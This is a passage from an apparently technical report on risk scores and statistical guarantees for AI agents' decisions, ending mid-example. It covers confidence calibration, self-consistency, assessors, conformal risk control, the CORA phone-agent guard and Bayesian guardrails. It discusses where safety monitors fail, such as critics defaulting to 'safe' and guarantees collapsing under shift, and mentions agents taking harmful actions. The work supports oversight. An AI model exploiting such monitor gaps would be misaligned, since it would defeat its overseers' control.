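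A risk score that becomes informative only at the end of a task comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that, halfway through long tasks, agents were 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and expected calibration error (ECE) had dropped from 0.46 to 0.34. Confidence early in a task predicted failure only weakly.

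Models are sometimes underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose with accuracy overall, but not steeply enough. On the easiest level of one test, models gave an average confidence of 80.5% and were right 92% of the time. Confidence also seems to depend on who wrote the answer. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when a user had supplied them, and as much as 60% when the same answers appeared as the model's own. Perhaps an operator could get a more accurate score by presenting the answer as someone else's work.

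It is less clear whether stated confidence can at least rank cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that it can, but that the numbers need recalibrating before they are read as probabilities. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six frontier models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or negatively related to it. The differences in confidence between models were large and stable, so the number mostly indicated which model had produced it. This study covered one narrow and unusual task, identifying a teenager's writing, so it doesn't refute the more positive result. It suggests, though, that operators should check the ranking on their own kind of task before relying on it.

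Training can help a model predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched its eventual results in text-based games. The model got better at recognising early on which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. In the notation of the first section, it learned something about $r(x)$, the chance of failing on input $x$. An operator can use that to send hard tasks to a person, but not to tell which of two attempts at the same task went wrong.

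### Asking the same question several times

An operator can score a decision's risk by running the same input several times and grouping the answers that mean the same thing. The risk score is the share of answers that differ from the most common one, so if eight answers out of ten agree, the score is 0.2. This method doesn't rely on the model's own confidence estimate, and it needs no labelled cases or training.

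Measuring agreement across ten runs takes ten times as much computation as a single run, and it works only for decisions that can be repeated. An agent can't refund the same customer ten times to check its consistency, although a developer could run copies in a simulation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to avoid the repeated runs by training a small model to predict how much its answers would agree and state that as its confidence. Models of that size otherwise report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The planned experiment failed, and only a version devised afterwards worked.

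A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on each task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the success rate. Succeeding in all five runs gives 1, four gives 0.36 and three gives 0.04, but failing all five also gives 1. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks than on its easier ones, probably because they failed the hardest ones so reliably. Comparing the five wrong answers still reveals the problem if they differ, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, the case gets a risk score of zero.

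Repeated sampling works best for lapses, where the model can do the task but sometimes doesn't. Strong models still lapse often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar ones, and a model passes a family only if it gets all four right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed only 86% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). They scored 100% when they needed to succeed only once in four attempts, which shows that they were able to answer the questions they sometimes got wrong.

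These errors were concentrated in a minority of families. If passing a family takes 16 correct answers, four for each of its four variants, a model that was right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, would pass only 61% of families. The actual figure was 86%. About 3% of all answers were wrong, and they all fell in the remaining 14% or so of families, where roughly one answer in five was wrong. If the model gets a question wrong one time in five, it has a 67% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in five tries, so repeated sampling would often reveal the problem.

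Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This makes the exam harder than a random sample of simple requests, so the percentages don't describe easy questions in general.

### Training an assessor

An assessor estimates the probability that a model will handle a new input correctly. It is trained on past inputs and a record of whether the model handled each one correctly. On Humanity's First Exam, mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so whether a question includes an image could serve as a crude risk score. But 58% of the questions include one, so an assessor is trained to find better predictors of failure.

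*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) emphasises that an assessor can make its prediction before the model runs. An operator can therefore send a case elsewhere, without running the model, if the assessor predicts almost certain failure. The assessor is also a separate system, so an outside auditor can build one, and the model has no chance to raise its score with a persuasive answer.

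The results depend heavily on the information the assessor has about the input. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) turned the text of each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and gave this to a standard classifier. They used 492 combinations of four kinds of embedding, three classifiers and 41 language models. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of more than 11,000 exam-style questions, and tested them on another part. Most performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

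Pacchiardi and colleagues also calculated what share of questions an operator could let the model answer while keeping errors among those answers below a chosen level. The most accurate model got 75% of all questions right. At a 20% error tolerance, the best combinations could accept a good share of questions. The share dropped sharply at 10%, and it was close to zero for every assessor at tolerances stricter than 5%. The same assessors did worse on BIG-Bench-Hard, a set of unfamiliar reasoning tasks, and different combinations performed best there.

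Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had more success by describing what makes a question hard. A language model rated each of 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning it needs, how much specialised knowledge, and how unusual it is. A further number captured how difficult the answer is to guess. These 19 numbers went into a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, with a separate one for each of 15 language models. Zhou and colleagues compared it with an assessor that used embeddings and with a language model they had fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The average AUROCs, which give more weight to the more accurate models, were:

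| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings of the question | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Using a model's average accuracy as the score for every question would give 0.5. The ratings also stayed fairly well calibrated, with ECE rising from 0.01 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new benchmarks. Training the random forest took only four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the fine-tuned model.

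Embeddings did much better here on familiar tasks than in PredictaBoard, probably because Zhou and colleagues mixed 63 tasks of very different difficulty. An assessor can get a high AUROC on such a mixture just by identifying which task a question comes from, without using anything specific to the question. This doesn't help within a single benchmark, and it can make predictions worse on a new one. For GPT-4o, the embedding assessor's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A high AUROC on a mixture of tasks may therefore be of little use to an operator whose cases are all of one kind.

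The rating method also worked less well for stronger reasoning models. Its AUROC for OpenAI's o1, which got 84% of the questions right, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that they had too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Newer models probably fail even fewer of these questions, which would give the assessor even fewer failures to learn from.

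### Why rare, severe failures get the weakest scores

Most of these studies used tasks on which the models fail often. The coding agents failed about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. If a failure happened only once in a million decisions, a collection the size of Zhou and colleagues' would have a 1.6% chance of containing even one example. Collecting 100 examples would take about 100 million graded answers.

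Some of the standard measures also stop being informative when failures are rare. If one decision in 1,000 fails, a scorer that gives every decision a risk of zero has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.001, which both look nearly perfect. Giving every decision the correct average risk improves the Brier score by one millionth. Pacchiardi and colleagues also report a version of the Brier score, due to Winkler, that avoids this problem by giving zero to a scorer that always predicts the average. AUROC avoids it too, but becomes very noisy. If the test set contains a single failure, AUROC depends entirely on where that failure ranks, and a scorer that guesses at random has about a 10% chance of getting 0.9 or better.

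Even a good warning sign can't justify a high score when failures are very rare. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of failures and 1% of successes. If one decision in 1,000 fails, a decision with the sign has about an 8% chance of failing. If one in a million fails, the chance is about one in 11,000. That is 90 times the average and may be worth acting on if the failure would be catastrophic, but readers will be tempted to round it to zero.

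Repeated sampling has the same weakness. If a query produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, ten samples will all look safe 99.9% of the time. (Jones and colleagues' elicitation probabilities are an attempt to measure chances this small for individual queries.)

Severity makes this harder, because a score for the chance of failure is the same for a formatting mistake and a deleted database if both are equally likely. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average. They instead treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. Their safety score is one minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the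 same 0.99 as one with serious violations in 1%. Most people would probably much prefer the first agent, which is a good reason to look at the frequency and severity of violations separately, as Rabanser and colleagues also do.

Common ways of training assessors may make them less sensitive to the largest errors. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested assessors on 20 ordinary prediction problems and found that they often predicted a model's squared error better when trained on a measure that gives less weight to the largest errors. They explain that very large errors tend to be unpredictable noise. This makes sense for estimating household energy use, but in a safety application the few largest errors may be the reason for having an assessor at all.

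Developers can create more examples by staging failures in simulations or by using milder failures as stand-ins, and some researchers hope that Bayesian estimates of harm will reduce the need for examples. But an assessor trained on staged or mild failures must then detect real, severe failures that it wasn't trained on. This is at least as demanding as moving to a new benchmark, where even the best assessor in Zhou and colleagues' study fell from 0.84 to 0.75. When real failures are this rare, there may be too few to measure how far the assessor's performance has dropped.

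## What conformal prediction guarantees

A risk score can be badly miscalibrated without its user knowing. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, provides a guarantee even then. It takes any model's predictions and uses a held-out sample to decide how much room for error to leave around them. The guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning it holds whatever the distribution of the data.

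### Building a prediction set

The simplest version is *split conformal prediction*. Take the doctor from the first section, who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure.

1. Train a model on some past patients.
2. Run it on 19 other patients and record how far each prediction was from the truth.
3. Choose an error level $\alpha$, say 10%. Sort the $n = 19$ errors and find the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so take the 18th smallest. Suppose it is 6 mmHg.
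4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 6. If the model predicts a fall of 12, the interval runs from 6 to 18.

This argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the new patient and the other 19 were equally likely to come in any order. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, from smallest to largest. The interval misses the true value only if the new error is one of the two largest, which has a 2 in 20 chance, so coverage is 90%. For the general case, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no two errors are equal, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

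This argument doesn't require an accurate model. An inaccurate model also gets 90% coverage, but its errors are large, so its intervals are too wide to be useful. The guarantee does require that the held-out patients have no influence on the model. If the developer had trained on them, the model's errors on them would be unusually small and the intervals too narrow. Even choosing between two finished models by their errors on the held-out sample breaks the guarantee.

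The same method works for labels. Suppose a model assigns each request a probability of being "safe" and a probability of being "harmful", and the error for a label is one minus its probability. The prediction set contains every label whose error is at most the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a request with an 80% probability of being safe gets the set {safe}, because the error for "harmful" is 0.8. A request with a 60% probability of being safe gets both labels, so the operator knows that harm can't be ruled out at this error level.

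### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is *marginal coverage*, an average over all new cases and over all the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. In practice, the developer draws one sample, sets one threshold and uses it for every later case, so the coverage of that threshold may be above or below 90%.

If the cases are independent and no errors tie, the coverage for a fixed sample follows a known distribution:

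$$\text{Beta}\big((1-\alpha)(n+1),\; \alpha(n+1)\big).$$

The true coverage has mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. With 19 held-out patients, it has about a 20% chance of being below 85%. With 99 patients the chance is 6%, and with 999 it is negligible. But *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) points out that, even with a large sample, about half of all held-out samples give a threshold whose coverage is at least slightly below the target.

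A developer who wants more assurance can set a higher coverage target. With 999 held-out cases, a target of 91.5% gives about 95% confidence that the true coverage is at least 90%. This confidence statement requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone isn't enough for a statement about one fixed sample.

### One-in-a-million error levels

Safety targets are usually much stricter than 10%. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, step 3 requires the $(n+1)$-th smallest of only $n$ errors, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and the prediction set contains every possible answer. With 19 patients, the lowest useful error level is 5%. An error level of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled cases.

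With exactly that many cases, the threshold equals the largest error in the sample, so a single wrong label could determine it. The one-in-a-million figure is also an average over held-out samples. To be 95% confident that this particular threshold misses fewer than one case in a million, the developer needs about three million cases, as under the $3/n$ rule. Conformal prediction gives each case its own prediction set, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed to show a very low failure rate.

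### Always answering "safe"

If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that always answers "safe" has 99.9% coverage, the same as its accuracy in the first section, but misses every harmful request. Split conformal prediction can produce the same result. Suppose a model gives "safe" a 99% probability on every request. Nearly all the held-out errors are 0.01, so at an error level of 1% the threshold will almost certainly be 0.01, and every prediction set will contain only "safe". The marginal guarantee holds even though the operator is never warned of a harmful request.

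Real monitors can have a milder version of this problem. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose model as a safety critic for AI agents that operate phones. Its accuracy was 87%, which they attribute to its defaulting to "safe", but it caught only 29% of the unsafe cases.

The remedy is to guarantee coverage separately for each outcome class. For harmful requests, the developer calculates the threshold from harmful held-out examples alone. With 99 such examples and an error level of 5%, the developer flags any request whose risk score is at or above the fifth-lowest score among them. A new harmful request has at most a 5% chance of scoring below that threshold, so the rule catches at least 95% of harmful requests on average.

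Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this needs about $1/\alpha$ examples of each class. With fewer, "harmful" stays in every prediction set, and the operator has to treat every request as suspect. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, the requirements are:

| Share of harmful requests missed | Harmful examples needed | Random requests to label | Harms missed per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19,000 | 50 |
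| 1% | 99 | 99,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the system misses one harm per million requests, and finding the harmful examples still takes about a million labelled cases. So the separate guarantee saves no labelling if the developer finds those examples by random sampling. Staged examples would take less work to obtain, but the guarantee requires them to be exchangeable with harmful requests from real use, and they probably aren't.

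The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the threshold that catches 95% of harms also flags 1% of safe requests, there will be 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. If the risk scores are no better than random, catching 95% of harms means flagging about 95% of all requests. Whether the guarantee is practical for an operator therefore depends on how well the scores discriminate between harmful and safe requests.

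The 95% is an average over all harmful requests, so the system could still miss every harmful request of one kind. Similarly, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that standard conformal methods for filtering out factual errors missed their coverage target within some categories of prompt. It is feasible to guarantee coverage separately for a few groups of inputs, but no distribution-free method can usefully guarantee it for every individual input.

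### Bounding an expected loss

Coverage treats all misses alike. *Conformal risk control*, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced, instead bounds the average of a *loss*, a number that measures how bad each outcome is. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be the loss on held-out case $i$ when the system acts on every case with a risk score up to $\tau$, scaled so that the worst possible loss is 1. The developer picks the largest $\tau$ for which

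$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible outcome on the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is then at most $\alpha$. The method also requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) specifies that the model must also stay fixed. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) shows that ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

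A developer can use the loss to represent severity, but the bound applies only to the average loss, so frequent minor violations can use up as much of the allowance as rare serious ones. The safety score in the previous section has the same problem. Rare harms are no easier to handle than before, because the extra 1 prevents $\alpha$ from going below $1/(n+1)$.

Feng and colleagues used this method in CORA, a guard for phone agents. A separately trained model scores the risk of each tap, swipe or typed text that the agent proposes. CORA lets the action go ahead if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise, a second model chooses whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or stop. The loss is 1 if a harmful action goes ahead and 0 otherwise. One of their experiments used 1,075 held-out actions and a 5% risk budget. Under the formula, the threshold can let through at most 52 harmful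 actions from that sample.

The CORA paper describes a 1% budget as meaning that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The formula guarantees less than this, because it averages over all proposed actions, including the ones CORA blocks. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions and CORA lets 2,000 through, 100 of those 2,000 could be harmful without exceeding the 1% budget, even though that is 5% of the actions that went ahead. If well under 1% of the proposed actions are harmful to begin with, labeling every action "safe" and letting it through also meets the budget.

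The test results were mixed. On 150 harmful tasks, CORA's rate of harmful actions was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent running without a guard. CORA was much better at intervening correctly, which it did on 80% of tasks, against 44% for AutoGLM. On 150 harmless tasks, it intervened needlessly only 0.4% of the time. (People wrote these tasks independently of the held-out sample, so the guarantee didn't formally apply to them.)

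On another benchmark, CORA caught 76% of unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones. Feng and colleagues report an F1 score of 66% for CORA and 19% for the safety critic, where F1 combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. These scores don't show that CORA is better, because the published rates imply that about half of CORA's test cases were unsafe, compared with about 5% of the critic's. If 5% of CORA's cases had been unsafe, the same rates of catching unsafe cases and flagging safe ones would have given it an F1 of about 14%.

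### Certifying language model answers

An operator usually cares about the error rate among the answers a system gives. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a system that answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. The paper bounds this error rate directly, with 90% confidence that the bound holds for the threshold chosen from the particular held-out sample.

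Kotte tested six open models on eight datasets, with tasks such as picking out names in text, answering factual questions and filling in the fields of a structured record. Target error rates ranged from 5% to 20%. The method certified only 51, 72 or 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, depending on which statistical bound it used. But none of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data, and across five random splits each bound had one violation, out of 261, 361 and 409 certificates respectively.

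So few combinations passed mainly because the models made too many mistakes. Average error was between 33% and 80% on seven of the datasets. Most of the certificates were probably for the structured records, where it was 3%. If a system's error rate is $\mu$ and the target $\alpha$ is lower, the system must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its cases. For example, suppose 24% of answers are wrong and the target is 10%. Even a perfect score, which withheld nothing but wrong answers, would have to withhold 15.6% of all answers. That leaves 8.4 wrong answers among every 84.4, which is exactly 10%. Real scores also withhold correct answers, so they have to abstain more often. An operator can work out this minimum from a simple estimate of the error rate before trying any conformal method.

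Conformal methods can also use incomplete evidence about rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one, aiming for the bound to hold for, say, 90% of prompts. Since a few samples would usually miss a rare unsafe answer, the method sets in advance how many to draw for each prompt. It checks the bounds using only prompts with enough samples, and gives these extra weight to make up for the ones it leaves out.

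The bounds were more informative than those from simpler methods in tests of Meta's Llama 3.2 on prompts that can elicit toxic text. But checking a bound of 100,000 safe answers still requires allowing up to 100,000 samples for at least some prompts. Even a valid 90% bound can be wrong for one prompt in ten, and those may be the most dangerous prompts.

### When use differs from the held-out sample

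All these guarantees rely on exchangeability, which fails if people start using the system differently. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, average coverage was 90.2% when the test cases resembled the held-out sample, but fell to 82.2% when the researchers drew certain kinds of test case more often.

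They fixed this by reweighting the held-out cases. If a kind of input is three times as common in use as in the held-out sample, each held-out case of that kind counts three times as much when setting the threshold. Coverage returned to 90.8% with the correct weights, and to 91.0% when they estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell held-out inputs from new ones.

Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of inputs only if the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. If an update makes the model fail on requests it used to handle, the old errors are no longer relevant, however the developer weights them. As with failure testing, the held-out population must also include every kind of input that occurs in use.

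Even when reweighting is valid, it makes the sample less informative. A common approximation for the *effective sample size*, where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$, is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that grows from 0.05% of the held-out population to 1% of use. In a sample of 10,000, about five cases come from this subgroup, and each gets a weight of about 21. The formula gives an effective size of about 8,300, even though everything the developer knows about the subgroup comes from those five cases. For certifying one particular threshold at a 5% error level, the sample counts as roughly 1,900 cases under Pournaderi's main bound, and as fewer than 500 under a cruder bound based only on the largest weight.

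The weights are also harder to estimate for language models, because a prompt can be any text, while each wing measurement consisted of five numbers. CORA's example of reweighting uses only how often people use each app. These weights could correct for people sending more messages and making fewer payments, but not for a new layout that leads the agent to press the wrong button in the payment app.

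Some changes in the data are too large for any reweighting to fix. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for instance from trivia questions to a different set of factual questions. The system exceeded its 10% error target in 14 of 16 transfers. Average error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so meeting the target would have required abstaining on at least a third of the cases. A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

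A stricter monitor, which abstained whenever it couldn't certify the error rate, had no violations in the same transfers. On easier data it answered 65% to 97% of cases. But it needs the correct outcome of every case, including those it doesn't answer. Kotte proves that a method that receives outcomes only for the cases it answers can't offer this guarantee under arbitrary changes in use, unless it never answers.

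## What can be guaranteed about a single decision

Conformal prediction covers 90% of cases on average, but an operator deciding whether to release one answer would prefer a guarantee for that answer. This guarantee, called *conditional coverage*, requires the prediction set to contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time for every possible input. Without assumptions about the data, only useless methods can offer this, and the assumptions that would allow a useful one are hard to justify for a language model.

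### Why data cannot rule out an exception

Suppose a monitor records a list of continuous measurements for each request to an AI agent, so no two requests are exactly alike. The monitor also has a large held-out sample of past requests, each labelled "succeeds" or "fails". For a new request, it outputs a prediction set containing one label, both or neither.

Suppose two worlds differ only in how often the agent succeeds on the new request, 99.9% of the time in one and 50% in the other. The request has no chance of appearing in the held-out sample, so in both worlds the sample looks the same and the monitor has to treat the request the same way.

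In the second world, both labels are equally likely to be right. To cover the outcome 90% of the time, the monitor has to include each label 90% of the time on average, so its sets contain 1.8 labels on average. It must then do the same in the first world, where "succeeds" alone would be right 99.9% of the time. More data doesn't help, because none of it is about this request.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) uses this kind of argument to show that a method with conditional coverage can't produce smaller sets than one that ignores the request. The latter reports both labels 90% of the time and neither label the other 10%, so it covers every request with 90% probability, but its output gives the operator no information about the request.

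The result is even worse for numerical predictions, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem due to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). If a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of repeating.

### Guarantees for every large group

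Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could guarantee something weaker, namely 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, however one defines the group.

A simple way to do this is to raise the overall coverage to 99.5%. At most 0.5% of all cases are then misses, so even if every miss fell in one group containing 10% of cases, that group's miss rate would be at most 5%. In general, this method requires an overall error level of $\alpha\delta$ to guarantee an error level of $\alpha$ in every group with a share of at least $\delta$.

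Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does essentially better than this when inputs never repeat. "Every group" includes groups whose members have nothing in common except that the method handles them badly, and the sample can't show which cases those are. For 95% coverage in every group, the costs are:

| Smallest group covered | Overall coverage needed | Fewest held-out cases | Interval width, compared with an ordinary 95% interval |
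|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 99.5% | 199 | 1.4 times |
| 1% of cases | 99.95% | 1,999 | 1.8 times |
| 0.1% of cases | 99.995% | 19,999 | 2.1 times |

The last column applies if the model's errors follow a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. The intervals are then still narrow enough to be useful. If the model is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the intervals have to be wide enough to include those errors and may become useless.

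The same arithmetic turns an aggregate reliability claim into a claim about groups. If a system fails on a share $R$ of all cases, a group with a share $\delta$ of the cases can have a failure rate of at most $R/\delta$. So if a system fails once in 1,000 decisions, any group that makes up 10% of use fails at most 1% of the time, and any group that makes up 1% fails at most 10% of the time. System A from the first section reaches this limit exactly, since all its failures fall in 1% of cases. A group that makes up 0.1% of use could fail every time, so for anything smaller, including a single decision, the aggregate claim gives no limit at all. (A developer who names a few groups in advance can do much better, because each group then has its own held-out cases.)

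### An interval for the risk itself

A prediction set for a reliable system will nearly always contain only "succeeds", so an operator would learn more from an interval for the risk, such as "this answer has between a 0% and 0.3% chance of failing". Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies such intervals. They only have to contain the true risk for a share $1-\alpha$ of cases on average, which is a fairly weak requirement. Even so, if inputs never repeat and the outcomes are uncertain, the intervals have a minimum average length that no amount of data can reduce.

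If a tester sees each case only once, a failure rate of about one in 1,000 with no visible pattern does not show how likely any single case is to fail. Every case might have a 0.1% chance of failing, or 0.1% of cases might be certain to fail and the rest certain to succeed. Both possibilities would produce the same data. A narrow interval around 0.1% would contain every case's true failure probability under the first possibility but none under the second, where each probability is either 0 or 1.

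If every case really does have the same risk $t$, and $t$ and $\alpha$ are both below one half, Barber's minimum expected length is

$$\ell(t,\alpha)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{t}{2\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \ge t,\\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{\alpha}{2t} & \text{if } \alpha < t.\end{cases}$$

For a constant risk of 0.001, this gives:

| Error level $\alpha$ | Minimum expected length | Wrong intervals allowed per million cases | Failures per million cases |
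|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.95 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the first row, an interval from 0 to 0.01 rules out serious risk only if it is correct, and the intervals can be wrong about 50,000 cases in a million. Only 1,000 cases fail, so the intervals could be wrong about every case that is certain to fail and still easily meet the guarantee. If the operator allows only 100 wrong intervals per million, the average length is 0.95, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

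Barber also works out the shortest intervals, which in this example run from zero to a random upper end that does not depend on the particular case. At the 5% level, the upper end is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.02. At the 0.01% level, nine intervals in ten run from 0 to 1.

An operator could get the 0.02 from the aggregate failure rate alone. If the average risk is 0.001, at most 5% of cases can have a risk above 0.02, because a larger share would by itself push the average over 0.001. In general, the share of cases with a risk above $c$ is at most $R/c$, where $R$ is the average risk (*Markov's inequality*). So when nothing distinguishes one case from another, the best distribution-free interval is basically a restatement of the failure rate.

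A risk score that separates cases helps. Barber's method groups cases by estimated risk and applies the same reasoning to each group's failure rate. With enough data on System A, the interval could shrink to almost zero width for the 99% of cases that never fail. But the interval, like any risk score, would still describe the average of a group, not the single case.

### Assumptions that make smaller intervals possible

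These results depend on never seeing the same input twice. Text is not continuous, so prompts can repeat, and Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, work out how much repetition is enough. If there are $M$ equally likely inputs and $n$ labelled cases, the intervals can shrink towards zero only if $M$ is well below $n^2$. Their length is then roughly proportional to

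$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}.$$

The $n^2$ comes from the same mathematics as the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people will more likely than not include two who share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. A sample of a million cases contains about 500 billion pairs, so repeats become rare once there are more than about a trillion possible inputs.

Lee and Barber's method starts with any model of the risk and checks it on inputs that occurred at least twice. If the system failed on an input that occurred only once, the model may have underestimated the risk, or the failure may have been bad luck. Two or more outcomes for the same input begin to distinguish these explanations. The method then puts the same margin around every prediction, including predictions for inputs that never appeared in the sample. This could work for short commands or forms with a few fields, but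 there are probably far more than a trillion plausible long conversations, so few would be likely to repeat in a sample.

With a language model, a developer can also create repeats by running the same query many times. By the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 clean runs of one query show with 95% confidence that its elicitation probability is below 0.1%. This guarantee applies to a single query and requires no assumptions about other queries. But it takes 3,000 graded answers, so it makes sense only for a few very important queries. It also covers only the randomness in the model's answers. If an agent proposes to delete a folder, running the query again won't reveal whether someone still needs the files.

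Another option is to assume that similar inputs have similar risks, so that near neighbours can stand in for repeats. If each input consists of $d$ measurements, Barber notes that the typical error of a nearest-neighbour estimate is then proportional to $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. Ignoring constants, a million cases give an error of 0.03 for two measurements, 0.14 for five and 0.87 for 100. Language model embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so this assumption helps only if requests really vary in just a few ways.

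The developer also has to know in advance how quickly the risk can change between neighbouring inputs, because the data can't establish this. For language models, a small change in wording can sometimes turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Any assumed limit on how quickly the risk changes is therefore least plausible for prompts designed to cause a failure.

A strong enough assumption can even give exact conditional coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has the stated coverage at every input if the outcomes follow a straight line plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. Few people would believe anything that simple about an AI agent, but a developer could consider a very large number of possible theories and use the data to decide between them, as Bayesian statisticians do.

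### Using the most pessimistic plausible theory

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety guardrail based on this idea. It would use a *Scientist AI*, which would explain data and estimate probabilities but wouldn't pursue goals of its own. When an AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the guardrail would block the action if the risk were above a chosen limit.

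*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how a guardrail could bound the risk of a single action. It starts with a set of theories of the world that are all equally consistent with the evidence. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' risk estimates can give a number that is much too low if the correct theory is outnumbered by theories that underestimate the risk. The highest estimate, however, is always at least as high as the correct theory's.

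In practice, some theories are much more plausible than others. Let $P(\tau)$ be the prior probability of theory $\tau$, and let $D$ be the data so far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability is

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau).$$

The guardrail then uses the most pessimistic theory that is still reasonably plausible. For example, suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, and there are three theories about what is in it:

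| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are temporary | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Another program uses some of them | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| The folder is the only backup | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

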